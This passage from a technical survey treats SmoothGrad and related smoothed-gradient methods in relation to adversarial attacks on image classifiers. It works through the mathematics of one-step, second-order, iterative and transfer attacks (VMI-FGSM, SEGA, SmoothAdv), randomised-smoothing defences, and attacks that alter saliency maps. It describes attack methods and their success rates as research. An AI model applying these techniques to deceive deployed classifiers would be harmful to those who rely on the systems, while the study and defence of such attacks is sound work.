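and the cosine between two independent estimates is about the square of this. If V is 100 times ‖g‖₂², which means that individual gradients are about ten times as long as their average, the values are:

| Samples | Estimate and limit | Two independent estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| 200 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

A SmoothGrad map may look stable with fifty samples, yet two runs could give quite different attack directions. The second column also suggests a simple test of whether n is large enough, which is to compute SmoothGrad twice with fresh noise and take the cosine between the two maps.

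### Pixel limits and lost signs

An attacker who must keep pixel values between 0 and 1 cannot always follow SmoothGrad. Suppose again that g = (3, 4) and the budget is 0.1, and that the pixel values are 0.5 and 0.02. The unrestricted attack would lower the second pixel by 0.08, but that pixel can fall by only 0.02.

Duhme and colleagues describe two ways to keep pixels within their limits. Some attacks calculate the perturbation and then clip it, which here gives (−0.06, −0.02) and lowers the score by 0.26. Auto-Frank-Wolfe, which they use for most values of p, includes the pixel limits in the optimisation. For an L2 budget, it moves each pixel in proportion to its derivative until the pixel reaches its limit, and uses the rest of the budget on the other pixels. The result is (−0.098, −0.02), which lowers the score by 0.37. Both perturbations change the first pixel more than the second,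 although SmoothGrad ranks the second pixel higher.

Such limits matter most in datasets such as MNIST, where most pixels are fully black, so an attacker cannot darken them even where SmoothGrad has a positive entry.

Taking absolute values can do more damage. If g = (3, −4), the absolute map is (3, 4). Reversing it and rescaling it to length 0.1 gives (−0.06, −0.08), which raises the score by 0.14, while the signed vector, reversed and rescaled the same way, lowers it by 0.5. In general, the cosine between g and its absolute version is the share of g's squared length that comes from positive entries minus the share from negative ones. If the two shares are equal, the cosine is 0, and a step along the absolute map doesn't change the score to first order. This applies to many published SmoothGrad maps of photographs, since Smilkov and colleagues used absolute values for ImageNet.

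### Matching an attack on the original network

A one-step attack on the original network uses ∇f(x). SmoothGrad gives the same L2 perturbation if ∇f_σ(x) points in the same direction as ∇f(x). Linear and quadratic functions meet this condition at every noise level, because smoothing leaves their gradients unchanged.

The smoothed explanation can also match the attack's perturbation when smoothing changes the gradient's length. If f depends on the input only through one weighted sum, f(x) = h(w·x), then the gradient at every noisy copy is a multiple of w, and so is the average. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) analyses smoothing for one such network, a single unit max(0, w·x). The unit's SmoothGrad vector is w·Φ(w·x/(σ‖w‖)), which always points along w. But when the unit is inactive, the raw gradient is zero, so an attacker using it would have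 no direction to follow.

If h is not always increasing, the two vectors can point in exactly opposite directions. With enough noise, this happens at half of all points on the zigzagging logit from the first section.

A function that depends only on the distance from some centre is another exact case. By symmetry, its smoothed version also depends only on that distance, so both gradients lie along the line through x and the centre.

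Deep ReLU networks rarely satisfy these conditions at the usual noise levels. A small attack might stay within one linear region, where the linear approximation to the logits is exact, as Roth and colleagues note. But SmoothGrad would return that region's gradient only if nearly all the noisy copies also stayed inside it.

If the gradient of f changes by at most K per unit of distance, then SmoothGrad differs from ∇f(x) by at most Kσ√d, where d is the number of features. The angle between the two is at most arcsin(Kσ√d/‖∇f(x)‖), provided the fraction is below 1. With 20% noise on a 224 by 224 colour image, σ√d is about 78, so the angle bound applies only if the network's gradient hardly varies.

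### Second-order attacks and the eigenvector condition

The second-order version of the question is whether adding curvature changes the direction of the perturbation. It is simpler here to let the attacker raise a loss, so that no sign needs reversing. Let g and H be the gradient and Hessian of the smoothed loss, which are its SmoothGrad and SmoothHess. With an L2 penalty of strength λ, the best perturbation is

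δ = (2λI − H)⁻¹ g

provided that 2λ is larger than L, the largest eigenvalue of H. This has the same form as CASO without its sparsity term.

For non-zero g, this perturbation is parallel to g exactly when g is an eigenvector of H. The proof is elementary and takes two steps:

1. If Hg = ηg for some number η, then (2λI − H)g = (2λ − η)g. Applying the inverse matrix to both sides gives δ = g/(2λ − η), which is parallel to g.
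2. Conversely, suppose δ = cg. The number c cannot be zero, because g is not. Multiplying both sides by 2λI − H gives g = c(2λI − H)g, so Hg = (2λ − 1/c)g, and g is an eigenvector.

The eigenvalue η can be zero, and the condition allows strong curvature in directions perpendicular to g. In the crease example, max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) at (0.4, 0.4) with σ = 0.2, SmoothGrad is (0.240, 0.240) and every entry of SmoothHess is 1.10. SmoothGrad is an eigenvector of SmoothHess with eigenvalue 2.20, so adding curvature makes the perturbation longer but does not change its direction. Singla and colleagues' rank-one theorem describes a case where the condition holds approximately for the unsmoothed loss.

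When the condition fails, the ranking of the features can reverse. Let g = (3, 4), let H have 10 and 0 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and let 2λ = 20. The first-order perturbation is g/20 = (0.15, 0.2). The second-order one is

(3/(20 − 10), 4/(20 − 0)) = (0.3, 0.2)

The second feature has the larger derivative, but the loss curves upwards along the first, so a large change to the first feature raises the loss more than its derivative at x suggests.

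The Kantorovich inequality limits the angle between the second-order perturbation and g. If a and b are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of 2λI − H, the cosine of that angle is at least 2√(ab)/(a + b). In the example, a is 10 and b is 20, so the cosine is at least 0.943, and its actual value is almost exactly that.

This bound also shows how much Singla and colleagues' choice of λ₂ could have made CASO and CAFO agree. Their setting gives a = 20 and b ≤ L + 20. Whatever the rank of the Hessian, the cosine is therefore at least 0.9997 if L is 1, but the guaranteed minimum falls to 0.57 if L is 180.

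### A fixed budget instead of a penalty

Attackers usually have a budget rather than a penalty. Torop and colleagues therefore optimise the second-order approximation over all perturbations with an L2 length of at most ε. In optimisation this is called a trust-region problem, because the approximation is trusted only within a certain distance. For raising the loss, δ is a solution if some number μ ≥ 0 satisfies three conditions:

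- (μI − H)δ = g;
- μ is at least L, the largest eigenvalue of H;
- either δ has length ε or μ = 0.

The first condition is the penalised formula with μ in place of 2λ. Each penalised solution therefore also solves the budgeted problem whose budget equals its own length. In the example, the perturbation (0.3, 0.2) is the best one for a budget of 0.361. Other budgets give other directions:

| Budget ε | μ | SmoothGrad alone | With curvature | Cosine |
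|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54.3 | (0.06, 0.08) | (0.068, 0.074) | 0.995 |
| 0.141 | 40 | (0.085, 0.113) | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.990 |
| 0.361 | 20 | (0.216, 0.288) | (0.3, 0.2) | 0.943 |
| 1 | 13.1 | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.95, 0.30) | 0.815 |

The ranking of the two features reverses at a budget of 0.141. For very small budgets, SmoothGrad alone is nearly optimal, because halving the budget ε halves the gradient's contribution but quarters the curvature's.

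A budget also makes the eigenvector condition stricter. Suppose g is an eigenvector with eigenvalue η. Substituting δ = εg/‖g‖₂ into the first condition gives μ = η + ‖g‖₂/ε. This must be at least L, so the perturbation of length ε along g is optimal only if

ε(L − η) ≤ ‖g‖₂

For larger budgets, the problem becomes what optimisers call the hard case. Keep the same H but let g = (0, 4), an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue 0. Up to a budget of 0.4, the best perturbation is (0, ε), which is in the direction SmoothGrad gives. With a budget of 0.5, there are two best perturbations, (0.3, 0.4) and (−0.3, 0.4). Each raises the loss by 2.05, while (0, 0.5) raises it by 2. SmoothGrad gives the first feature a value of 0, but both of the best perturbations change it, in opposite directions.

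In the extreme case, g = 0 and SmoothGrad gives no direction, but if the loss curves upwards along some direction, moving either way along that direction increases it. This can happen at a point where the score falls by the same amount on both sides.

Torop and colleagues equate this attack with Smooth CASO without its penalties, which also leaves out the budget. With no penalty and no budget, the second-order approximation of the loss can increase without limit, so no perturbation maximizes it. For the two methods to be equivalent, Smooth CASO would have to drop only its sparsity penalty, set 2λ₂ to the μ that fits the budget, and use SmoothHess in place of the averaged Hessian.

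Their way of solving the problem introduces another difference. The problem can be solved exactly by converting it into a convex one, but that requires about d² variables. To reduce computation, they keep only the eigenvectors of SmoothHess with the largest eigenvalues in absolute value, until these account for a set proportion of the total (98% for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, 80% for CIFAR-10). They then search only among combinations of these eigenvectors, which drops any part of SmoothGrad that lies outside their span. In the example with g = (3, 4), the first feature's direction accounts for all the curvature, so with a budget of 0.1 the reduced problem gives (0.1, 0). That raises the loss by 0.35, while a step of the same size along SmoothGrad would raise it by 0.518 and the exact solution by 0.520. Adding g to the retained directions would correct this with almost no extra computation,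 because the solution for the reduced Hessian always lies in the span of g and the retained eigenvectors.

The L-infinity version is much harder. *Gradient ℓ1 Regularization for Quantization Robustness* (2020) examines the same mathematical problem for small changes to a network's weights. It shows that finding the largest second-order term under an L-infinity bound is NP-hard even when H has no negative eigenvalues, so no efficient general method is known. An L-infinity attack that uses SmoothHess would therefore have to approximate the solution.

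### Repeated steps

PGD recomputes the gradient after each step. If it starts at x and attacks f_σ with an L2 budget, its perturbation stays parallel to the SmoothGrad vector g as long as the smoothed gradient is parallel to g at every point it visits. Projection keeps this direction because it only shortens the perturbation, but a random starting point usually changes it.

For a quadratic function, the gradient after a first step δ is g + Hδ. Because δ is parallel to g, the new gradient is parallel to g exactly when g is, again, an eigenvector of H. In the example with g = (3, 4), a first step of (0.06, 0.08) changes the loss gradient to (3.6, 4). PGD then turns towards the first feature and, with small enough steps, approaches (0.068, 0.074), the solution of the budgeted problem.

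Under L-infinity, the steps depend only on the signs of the gradient's entries, so the requirement is weaker. If no entry changes sign along the way, PGD ends at the same perturbation as FGSM, even if the entries change in size. In the example, both entries stay positive as the loss rises, so both attacks give (0.1, 0.1).

L2 PGD also stays on a straight line when the loss depends on the input only through one weighted sum of its coordinates. This is true of a two-class ReLU network while the attack stays inside one linear region, because the loss there depends only on the difference between the two logits, which is a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant. With more classes, the relative probabilities of the wrong classes usually change as the input moves, which changes the direction of the loss gradient.

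If the path is not exactly straight, smoothing limits how much it can bend, because the curvature of f_σ is at most G/σ, where G is the largest norm of f's gradient. Within a budget of ε, the smoothed gradient can change by at most Gε/σ, so every step and the final perturbation lie within an angle of arcsin(Gε/(σ‖g‖₂)) of the first step. If G is five times ‖g‖₂, σ is 0.2 and ε is 0.01, this angle is 14 degrees. At ε = 0.04 it reaches 90 degrees, and the bound no longer ensures that the directions are similar.

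*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) uses a similar argument without smoothing, for networks with random weights. It shows that, with high probability, the output's absolute value is at most *a*, its gradient has a length of at least *C*, and the gradient changes by at most *C*/3 within a distance of 2*a*/*C*. The gradient therefore stays within about 19 degrees of its original direction, and following it changes the output's sign within that distance. Trained networks may behave differently. Mądry and colleagues found that larger PGD perturbations moved away from the gradient at the original image.

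Some explanation methods also take repeated steps. *IG2* (2024) builds its explanation from gradient steps that it rescales by their L2 length, as PGD does. The only difference the paper identifies is that an attack keeps the input within a small neighbourhood of the original. With the same objective, starting point and step size, the two would follow the same path until the attack reached the edge of that neighbourhood.

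## Smoothed gradients and curvature used as attacks

A reversed SmoothGrad vector is the best small L2 step for lowering the smoothed score, but it might not fool the original network. Torop and colleagues tested this in 2023 by using several explanations to perturb images.

### The SmoothHess attack test

They attacked the softmax probability of the predicted class under an L2 budget, with the one-step attack for gradients alone and the trust-region attack where a method also gave a Hessian. The score is the percentage of images that keep their original prediction, so a lower score means a stronger attack. For a ResNet-18 classifier and 200 CIFAR-10 images, the scores were:

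| Perturbation | ε = 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random direction | 100 | 99.5 | 99.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 |
| Raw gradient | 69.0 | 51.5 | 41.0 | 34.0 | 21.5 |
| Raw gradient + Hessian | 68.0 | 51.5 | 40.5 | 32.5 | 22.0 |
| SoftPlus gradient | 66.5 | 47.5 | 36.0 | 29.5 | 8.5 |
| SoftPlus gradient + Hessian | 64.5 | 42.0 | 31.0 | 23.5 | 7.5 |
| SmoothGrad | 65.0 | 42.0 | 27.5 | 17.0 | 0.0 |
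| SmoothGrad + SmoothHess | 62.5 | 38.5 | 26.5 | 15.0 | 4.5 |

At a budget of 0.3, SmoothGrad changed 27 more predictions than the raw gradient. Adding SmoothHess changed only two more, too few to show a real difference. The largest gain from adding SmoothHess on CIFAR-10 was seven images, at a budget of 0.2. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with 400 images each, adding it never weakened the attack but changed at most ten more predictions. Most of the benefit therefore came from smoothing the gradient. On CIFAR-10, adding the unsmoothed Hessian changed the result by at most three images. This Hessian contains the curvature of softmax but not the kinks of the ReLU units.

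SmoothGrad's lead over the raw gradient grew with the budget, from 4 percentage points at 0.1 to 21.5 at 1.0. As with the zigzagging logit in the first section, the derivative at a point predicts the effect of tiny moves well but becomes a poor guide for larger ones.

At a budget of 1.0, the attack with SmoothGrad alone changed every prediction, while the attack that added SmoothHess failed to change nine. Torop and colleagues suggest that the network is too complex over this larger area for the SmoothHess term to help. Another possible explanation is that searching only among the main eigenvectors of SmoothHess can discard part of the SmoothGrad vector. The different noise levels could also have contributed. They were 0.027 with SmoothHess and 0.055 without, chosen on only 50 validation images.

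### Noise levels chosen for attack

Torop and colleagues tuned σ separately for each method and budget, trying about 10 to 30 values and keeping the one that gave the strongest attacks on validation images. They did not use the rule σ = ε/√d, because it suits the network's average behavior near an input, while an attack depends on the extreme behavior there.

The σ values tuned for attacks were much larger than those that best predicted the network's output. Within a distance of 1.0 on CIFAR-10, SmoothGrad predicted best with σ ≈ 0.014 and attacked best with σ ≈ 0.055. Within a distance of 0.5 on Fashion-MNIST, it predicted best with 0.013 and attacked best with 0.2. The prediction test used logits and the attack used probabilities, which may explain part of the gap.

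With σ = 0.022, the value chosen for SmoothGrad at a budget of 0.3, the noise has a length of about 1.2, four times the budget. But this length is spread over 3,072 dimensions, so the noise typically moves the image by only 0.022 along the line of the attack. The averaging therefore covers only a small part of the attack's path.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, all the noise levels chosen for CIFAR-10 are below the 10% to 20% SmoothGrad users usually choose for explanations. The test shows that some SmoothGrad vector makes a strong attack at each budget, but that vector may not be the one in a published saliency map.

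These attacks also computed the perturbation only once. An attacker with full access to a network can recompute the gradient after every step, which leaves little need for smoothing. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) attacked a ResNet-50 network using raw gradients and an L-infinity budget of 16/255. One step of FGSM fooled the network on 49.2% of images, and ten smaller steps fooled it on 99.6%.

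### Why transfer attacks average gradients

Averaging is more useful when the attacker cannot inspect the target. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes a perturbation on a source model and applies it to a different target model, hoping that it fools both.

In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018), Wu, Zhu and colleagues proposed that accurate networks have similar loss surfaces on a large scale but different small fluctuations. Suppose the source network's loss gradient is (1, 2) and the target network's is (1, −2). The first entry is a shared trend, and the second is a fluctuation that averages to zero over nearby inputs. A step of length 0.1 along the source's raw gradient lowers the target's loss by 0.13. A step of the same length along the averaged gradient, (1, 0), raises it by 0.1.

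To illustrate this on real networks, they took one image and split the raw gradient of a ResNet-34 into a part along its averaged gradient and a perpendicular remainder. A small step in either direction changed the ResNet-34's prediction. A small step along the average also changed a DenseNet-121's prediction, but even a large step along the remainder did not. Over 5,000 images, averaging also brought the source network's gradient closer in direction to the target network's, and using more samples brought it closer still.

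Their variance-reduced attack repeats two calculations:

G_t = (1/m) Σᵢ ∇J(x_t + δᵢ), with δᵢ ~ N(0, σ²I)

x_{t+1} = proj(x_t + α · sign(G_t))

where J is the cross-entropy loss, α is the step size and proj returns the image to the L-infinity budget and the valid pixel range. G_t is SmoothGrad applied to the loss. The attack then keeps only the signs and recalculates the average at each new point.

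In their 2018 ImageNet experiments, the raw attack took 100 steps, while the averaged attack took five steps with 20 noisy copies each, so both computed 100 gradients per image. The table gives the percentage of images on which the perturbation fooled the target:

| Source and target | Raw gradient | Averaged gradient |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 to ResNet-152 | 50.1 | 80.6 |
| ResNet-152 to DenseNet-121 | 52.5 | 81.3 |
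| VGG-13 to ResNet-152 | 14.3 | 33.5 |
| VGG-13 to VGG-19 | 90.6 | 96.4 |

The gain was smallest between the two VGG networks, where the raw attack already transferred well. Averaging also helped little when the source was LeNet, a small network with only 76.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10. This fits the explanation, since a poor classifier may share too little of the large-scale trend for averaging to recover.

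An intermediate noise level worked best, about 15 for a ResNet-18 source and 20 for a DenseNet-161 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255 (6% to 8% of the range). The noise has to be large enough to average out the fluctuations but small enough that the average still describes the loss near the image.

The survey by Liu and colleagues describes an attack that requires less computation. It takes one random step before computing the gradient, which moves the calculation away from the irregular surface around the original image. However, a single gradient cannot cancel fluctuations as an average does.

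### Variance tuning and flat maxima

*Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning* (2021) compares transfer to generalisation in machine learning: a perturbation can overfit its source model as a model can overfit its training data. It corrects each gradient with

V(x) = E[∇J(x′)] − ∇J(x)

where the average runs over points x′ in a bounded neighbourhood of x. Despite its name, "gradient variance", V is a difference between two gradients and is unrelated to VarGrad. In the rule that Wang and colleagues give in their benchmark, the attack adds V to the gradient at the current point. The raw gradient then cancels, leaving only the neighbourhood average. This would not happen exactly if an implementation reused V from the previous step.

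The full attack, VMI-FGSM, also uses momentum, a running total of past gradients:

g_{t+1} = μg_t + ḡ_t / ‖ḡ_t‖₁

where ḡ_t is the neighbourhood average and μ controls how quickly older gradients fade. Each step follows the sign of g_{t+1}. MI-FGSM is the same attack with the raw gradient in place of ḡ_t, so comparing the two isolates the effect of averaging.

The benchmark used 1,000 images, with ResNet-50 as the source and ten steps for each iterative attack. These are the percentages of images misclassified:

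| Attack | ResNet-50 (source) | VGG-16 | ViT (transformer) | Average of 13 models and defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated FGSM | 99.6 | 36.5 | 7.5 | 27.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9 | 57.9 | 14.5 | 38.3 |
| VMI-FGSM | 99.6 | 70.8 | 31.9 | 52.7 |

Averaging did not improve the attack on the source model but more than doubled its success against the transformer. However, each averaged step requires many gradients, so VMI-FGSM used more computation than MI-FGSM. The 2018 comparison, which fixed the number of gradients, is better evidence that the averaging itself helps.

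Random sampling may not be essential. EMI-FGSM, which averages gradients at points along the previous step's direction, scored 54.7%. Another attack, GRA, reached 67.9%.

Recent papers often attribute such results to "flat maxima". *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) argues that perturbations at sharp peaks of the loss depend on details of the source model, while those at broad peaks transfer better. Suppose the source's loss has two bell-shaped peaks, one of height 2 and width 0.05 and the other of height 1.5 and width 0.5. An attack that maximizes the raw loss selects the first. Smoothing with σ = 0.1 reduces the heights to 0.89 and 1.47, so an attack that maximizes the smoothed loss selects the second. If the target has the same loss surface shifted by 0.1, its loss is 0.27 at the source's sharp peak and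 1.47 at the broad one.

An attack needs the loss to be both flat and high enough to change the prediction. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) first used an objective that combined the gradient at the current point with gradients at three neighbours, but after about seven iterations the combined gradient changed sign and no longer led towards higher loss. The paper solved this by explicitly raising the loss at the neighbours too. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Residual Perturbation Attack* (2025) argues that earlier methods relied too much on flatness at individual points. It builds a reference direction from all past gradients and measures flatness using the difference between the current gradient and that direction.

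### SEGA: averaging over noise and models

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SEGA*, applied smoothing to models that rate the quality of an image without a reference copy. The output is a score from 0 to 100, and the attacker tries to move it as far as possible. SEGA averages gradients over noisy copies and over K source models:

ĝ = (1/(Km)) Σₖ Σᵢ ∇f_k(x + δᵢₖ)

The attack then adds ±ε · M ⊙ sign(ĝ) to the image, where the mask M is 0 for pixels the attack leaves unchanged and 1 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The mask excludes pixels with small averaged gradients and pixels where people would notice a change of size ε. The attack lowers scores above 50 and raises the rest, so it needs the target's score for the original image but no other access to the target.

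| Method | Vector | Difference from SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | Mean of ∇f(x + δ) | None |
| Variance-reduced attack | Sign of the mean of ∇J(x_t + δ) | Loss, signs only, repeated steps |
| VMI-FGSM | Sign of momentum plus the mean of ∇J near x_t | As above, with momentum and a bounded neighbourhood |
| SEGA | Masked sign of the mean of ∇f_k(x + δ) | Several models, signs only, some pixels excluded |

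Liu and colleagues attacked the image-quality model DBCNN to separate the effect of smoothing from the effect of combining models. They measured the rank correlation between the model's scores before and after the attack. This correlation is 1 if the attack does not change the order of the images.

| Smoothing | Source models | Rank correlation | Mean change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 1 | 0.836 | 7.0 |
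| No | 3 | 0.786 | 7.8 |
| Yes | 1 | 0.670 | 9.1 |
| Yes | 3 | 0.571 | 10.4 |

Smoothing one model disrupted the order more than combining three unsmoothed ones. In some tests, an older attack called OUAP was stronger than SEGA. On the KonIQ-10k dataset, with LinearityIQA as the target, OUAP lowered the correlation to 0.560, while SEGA lowered it to 0.800. Liu and colleagues attribute such cases to OUAP's more visible perturbations.

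The best noise level was again small. SEGA used σ = 10/255, about 4% of the pixel range, and transferred less well at 25/255, which is close to the bottom of SmoothGrad's usual range. A theorem in the paper describes the trade-off. If each source model's score differs from the target's by at most C, and the target's gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance, then the error in the averaged gradient is at most about

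(Lσ + C/σ)√d

The first term grows with the noise because the copies move away from x. The second shrinks with the noise because smoothing reduces the effect of differences between models. The factor √d in the second term is unnecessary, since these differences can add at most 0.8C/σ to the error in any direction. The theorem also excludes most ReLU targets because their gradients jump.

Liu and colleagues describe SEGA as the first use of Gaussian smoothing in adversarial attacks, but Wu and colleagues had already used it in 2018.

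### Randomised smoothing as a defence

Randomised smoothing, which gives an input the most common label among its noisy copies, provides a guarantee against small perturbations. Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label and p_B the probability for the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that no perturbation with an L2 length below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

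can change the label, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.32. Salman and colleagues gave a shorter proof, based on how fast a smoothed function can change. Moving the input a distance r changes Φ⁻¹ of each probability by at most r/σ, so the two labels cannot tie before r reaches R.

In practice, the classifier estimates these probabilities by sampling, so the guarantee holds only with high probability. Salman and colleagues allowed a 0.1% chance of error.

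A perturbation made from an ordinary network's averaged gradients may have little effect on such a classifier. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, a classifier with this defence had an error rate of 27.4% under MI-FGSM and 30.5% under VMI-FGSM. It might have made some of these errors without any attack.

### Attacking the average probability

Salman and colleagues designed the SmoothAdv attack for these classifiers. It uses PGD with an L2 budget to raise the loss of the average probability. At each point, it moves in the direction opposite to the SmoothGrad vector for p, the probability of the correct class.

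Raising the average loss would generally give a different direction. Since ∇p = p∇log p, the gradient of the log of the average is

∇log E[p] = E[p ∇log p] / E[p]

This is a weighted average of the log-probability gradients, where noisy copies with a higher probability of the correct class get more weight. E[∇log p] gives every copy equal weight. The two averages are equal exactly when p and ∇log p are uncorrelated across the copies.

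Suppose there are two classes and two noisy copies, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.01 for the correct class. An attacker could do one of two things:

| Change | Average probability | Increase in average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Lower 0.9 to 0.4 | 0.455 to 0.205 | 0.41 |
| Lower 0.01 to 0.0001 | 0.455 to 0.450 | 2.30 |

The first change makes the network misclassify another copy. The second raises the average loss far more, but only by making the network more confident in its wrong answer on a copy it already misclassifies. An attacker who maximises the average loss can therefore waste the perturbation budget on copies that the network already misclassifies.

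The variance-reduced transfer attack maximises the average loss. This suits its purpose of finding a perturbation that fools an ordinary network and still works when the input or the model changes slightly.

Salman and colleagues reuse the same noise vectors at every step, which they expect to stabilise the attack. With one noisy copy of the input, the two objectives are identical, and SmoothAdv was weaker than ordinary PGD on the underlying network. SmoothAdv grew stronger as they added copies, up to about 128. They also tried estimating the gradient from function values with Stein's lemma, which works even for a classifier that outputs only labels. This attack was weak, probably because the estimate was too noisy. For a linear function of 3,072 features, an estimate from 128 copies typically has an error nearly five times the length of the gradient.

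They also used SmoothAdv to generate training examples. In 2019, training on these examples raised the share of CIFAR-10 images that the smoothed classifier labelled correctly, with a guaranteed radius of at least 1, from 22% to 38%. On ImageNet, the share with a guaranteed radius of about 0.5 rose from 49% to 56%. Training on attacks against the unsmoothed network produced noticeably weaker guarantees.

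## Perturbations that change the explanation

An explanation attack is a small change to an input that alters its saliency map while leaving the prediction nearly unchanged. The attacks described so far aim to change the prediction, regardless of the map. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues, 2020) gives credit scoring as an example. An applicant could alter the input so that the decision seems to rest on a forbidden feature, then contest the decision. A lender could instead alter the network so that its outputs stay the same but its maps show no reliance on such a feature. Only the applicant's attack perturbs the input, and it is the one that averaging over noisy inputs might prevent.

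The attacker looks for the perturbation within a budget ε that changes the explanation map as much as possible without changing the predicted class. Attacks differ in how they measure the change in the map. A top-k attack lowers the rank of the highest-ranked pixels, a mass-centre attack moves the centre of the map's brightness, and a targeted attack makes the map resemble a chosen picture. Some attacks also keep the network's outputs close to their original values.

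### How a small change can turn the gradient

A perturbation v changes the score by about g·v + ½vᵀHv and the gradient by about Hv, where g and H are the score's gradient and Hessian at x. Suppose v has length ε, is perpendicular to g, and lies along an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue η. The score then changes by about ηε²/2, while the gradient changes by about ηε, which is much larger when ε is small.

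For example, f = x₁ + 50x₂² has the gradient (1, 0) at the origin, so the second feature seems irrelevant. Moving the input by (−0.02, 0.02) leaves the score at exactly 0 but turns the gradient by 63 degrees, to (1, 2), so the second feature now seems twice as important as the first.

To bound the change, follow the straight line from x to x + v and add up the changes in the gradient along the way:

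∇f(x + v) − ∇f(x) = ∫₀¹ H(x + tv) v dt

If the spectral norm of H is at most K everywhere on this line, the gradient changes by at most K‖v‖₂. In the example, K is 100, so the bound is 2.8, and the actual change is 2. Dombrowski and colleagues derive the same kind of bound for any path between the two inputs, using the Frobenius norm of H, which is never smaller than the spectral norm. Wang and colleagues, who proved the smoothing identity in 2020, give a version that uses only the Hessian at x. This version relies on a Taylor approximation, so it can fail if the function curves more sharply nearby.

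Software usually rescales a map before displaying it, so a change in the gradient's direction matters more than a change in its length. As in the earlier angle bounds, the gradient turns by at most arcsin(Kε/‖g‖₂), so inputs with short gradients are the easiest to attack.

For a ReLU logit, no finite K exists, because even the shortest step across a crease changes the gradient by the full jump. The logit's zero Hessian also hinders the attacker, who needs the derivative of the map to improve the perturbation step by step. Researchers usually avoid this by computing the perturbation on a version of the network with SoftPlus units.

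### Why averaging slows the change

SmoothGrad's limit is the gradient of f_σ, so the matrix that controls how fast it changes is SmoothHess. Let G be the Lipschitz constant of f, so that its gradient is never longer than G. For any direction u of length 1, the second-order Stein identity gives

uᵀ∇²f_σ(x)u = E[(u·δ)(u·∇f(x + δ))] / σ²

The second factor is at most G in size, and the average size of u·δ is σ√(2/π). The curvature of f_σ in every direction is therefore at most √(2/π)·G/σ, or about 0.8G/σ, slightly below the G/σ used earlier for repeated attacks. Moving the input a distance ε changes SmoothGrad's limit by at most

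0.8Gε/σ

The bound does not depend on the number of features, and doubling the noise level halves it. Like the Stein identity, it also applies to ReLU networks.

Agarwal and colleagues gave a bound of this form in 2021 for SmoothGrad and for C-LIME, which has the same limit. Their constant, G/(2σ), is too small. For f = |x|, G is 1, so their constant is 0.5/σ, but the smoothed gradient has a slope of 0.8/σ at x = 0. Their proof uses Pinsker's inequality, which bounds how much two probability distributions can differ, and applying it carefully gives G/σ.

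Wang and colleagues assume instead that the score always lies between −F and F. The formula for SmoothHess from function values has two terms, each at most F/σ² in size, so a perturbation of length ε changes the smoothed gradient by at most 2Fε/σ². This bound applies even to scores with jumps, but it can be loose. For a probability, F is 1, so with σ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1 the bound is 5. By Stein's lemma, however, the smoothed gradient of a probability is never longer than 0.4/σ, or 2 here, so two such gradients can differ by at most 4. Subtracting 0.5 from the probability tightens the bound from 5 to 2.5, because it lowers F to 0.5 without changing the gradient.

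Both results bound the absolute change in the vector, but averaging can also shorten the vector, which makes its direction easier to change. Both also describe the limit of infinitely many noisy copies. With a finite number of copies, a ReLU network's map still jumps, and an attacker who knows the noise vectors could target those jumps.

### Smoothed maps under attack

Wang and colleagues attacked maps of ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with L-infinity budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. They measured the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between the maps before and after the attack and combined the four budgets into one area, which would be 3 if the two maps were perpendicular at every budget. For the top-k attack, the areas were:

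| Map | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| SmoothGrad with uniform noise | 0.67 | 0.41 |

On ImageNet, smoothing roughly halved the change in the explanation. On CIFAR-10 it helped little, and by rank correlation SmoothGrad was less stable than the raw gradient. The noise was 20% of the pixel range on ImageNet and 10% for SmoothGrad on CIFAR-10, which may account for part of the difference. The researchers also multiplied the raw and smoothed gradients by the input. Because the attack barely changes the image, this multiplication may make the maps from before and after the attack look more alike than the gradients are.

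A perturbation against the raw gradient takes much less computation than one against SmoothGrad, so an attacker might try it on both. On 200 ImageNet images, perturbations against the raw gradient changed Integrated Gradients considerably more than they changed either smoothed map.

Agarwal and colleagues tested stability on their three small tabular datasets, using random neighbours of each input instead of an attack. The largest change in the SmoothGrad map among ten neighbours was close to zero once they averaged about 200 noisy copies. Smaller noise levels again needed fewer copies, although the theorem gives a weaker guarantee as σ falls. The theorem does not account for sampling error, which probably dominated the results when the number of copies was small.

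### A guarantee for the highest-ranked pixels

Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, extended the guarantee of randomised smoothing from labels to maps. Their method, Sparsified SmoothGrad, works as follows:

1. At each noisy copy, rank the features by the absolute value of their derivatives.
2. Replace the highest-ranked fraction τ with 1 and the rest with 0.
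3. Average the results over the copies.

Each feature's value is then the share of copies in which it ranks near the top. As with the probabilities in randomised smoothing, moving the input a distance ε changes Φ⁻¹ of each share by at most ε/σ. A feature with share a therefore stays above a feature with share b if

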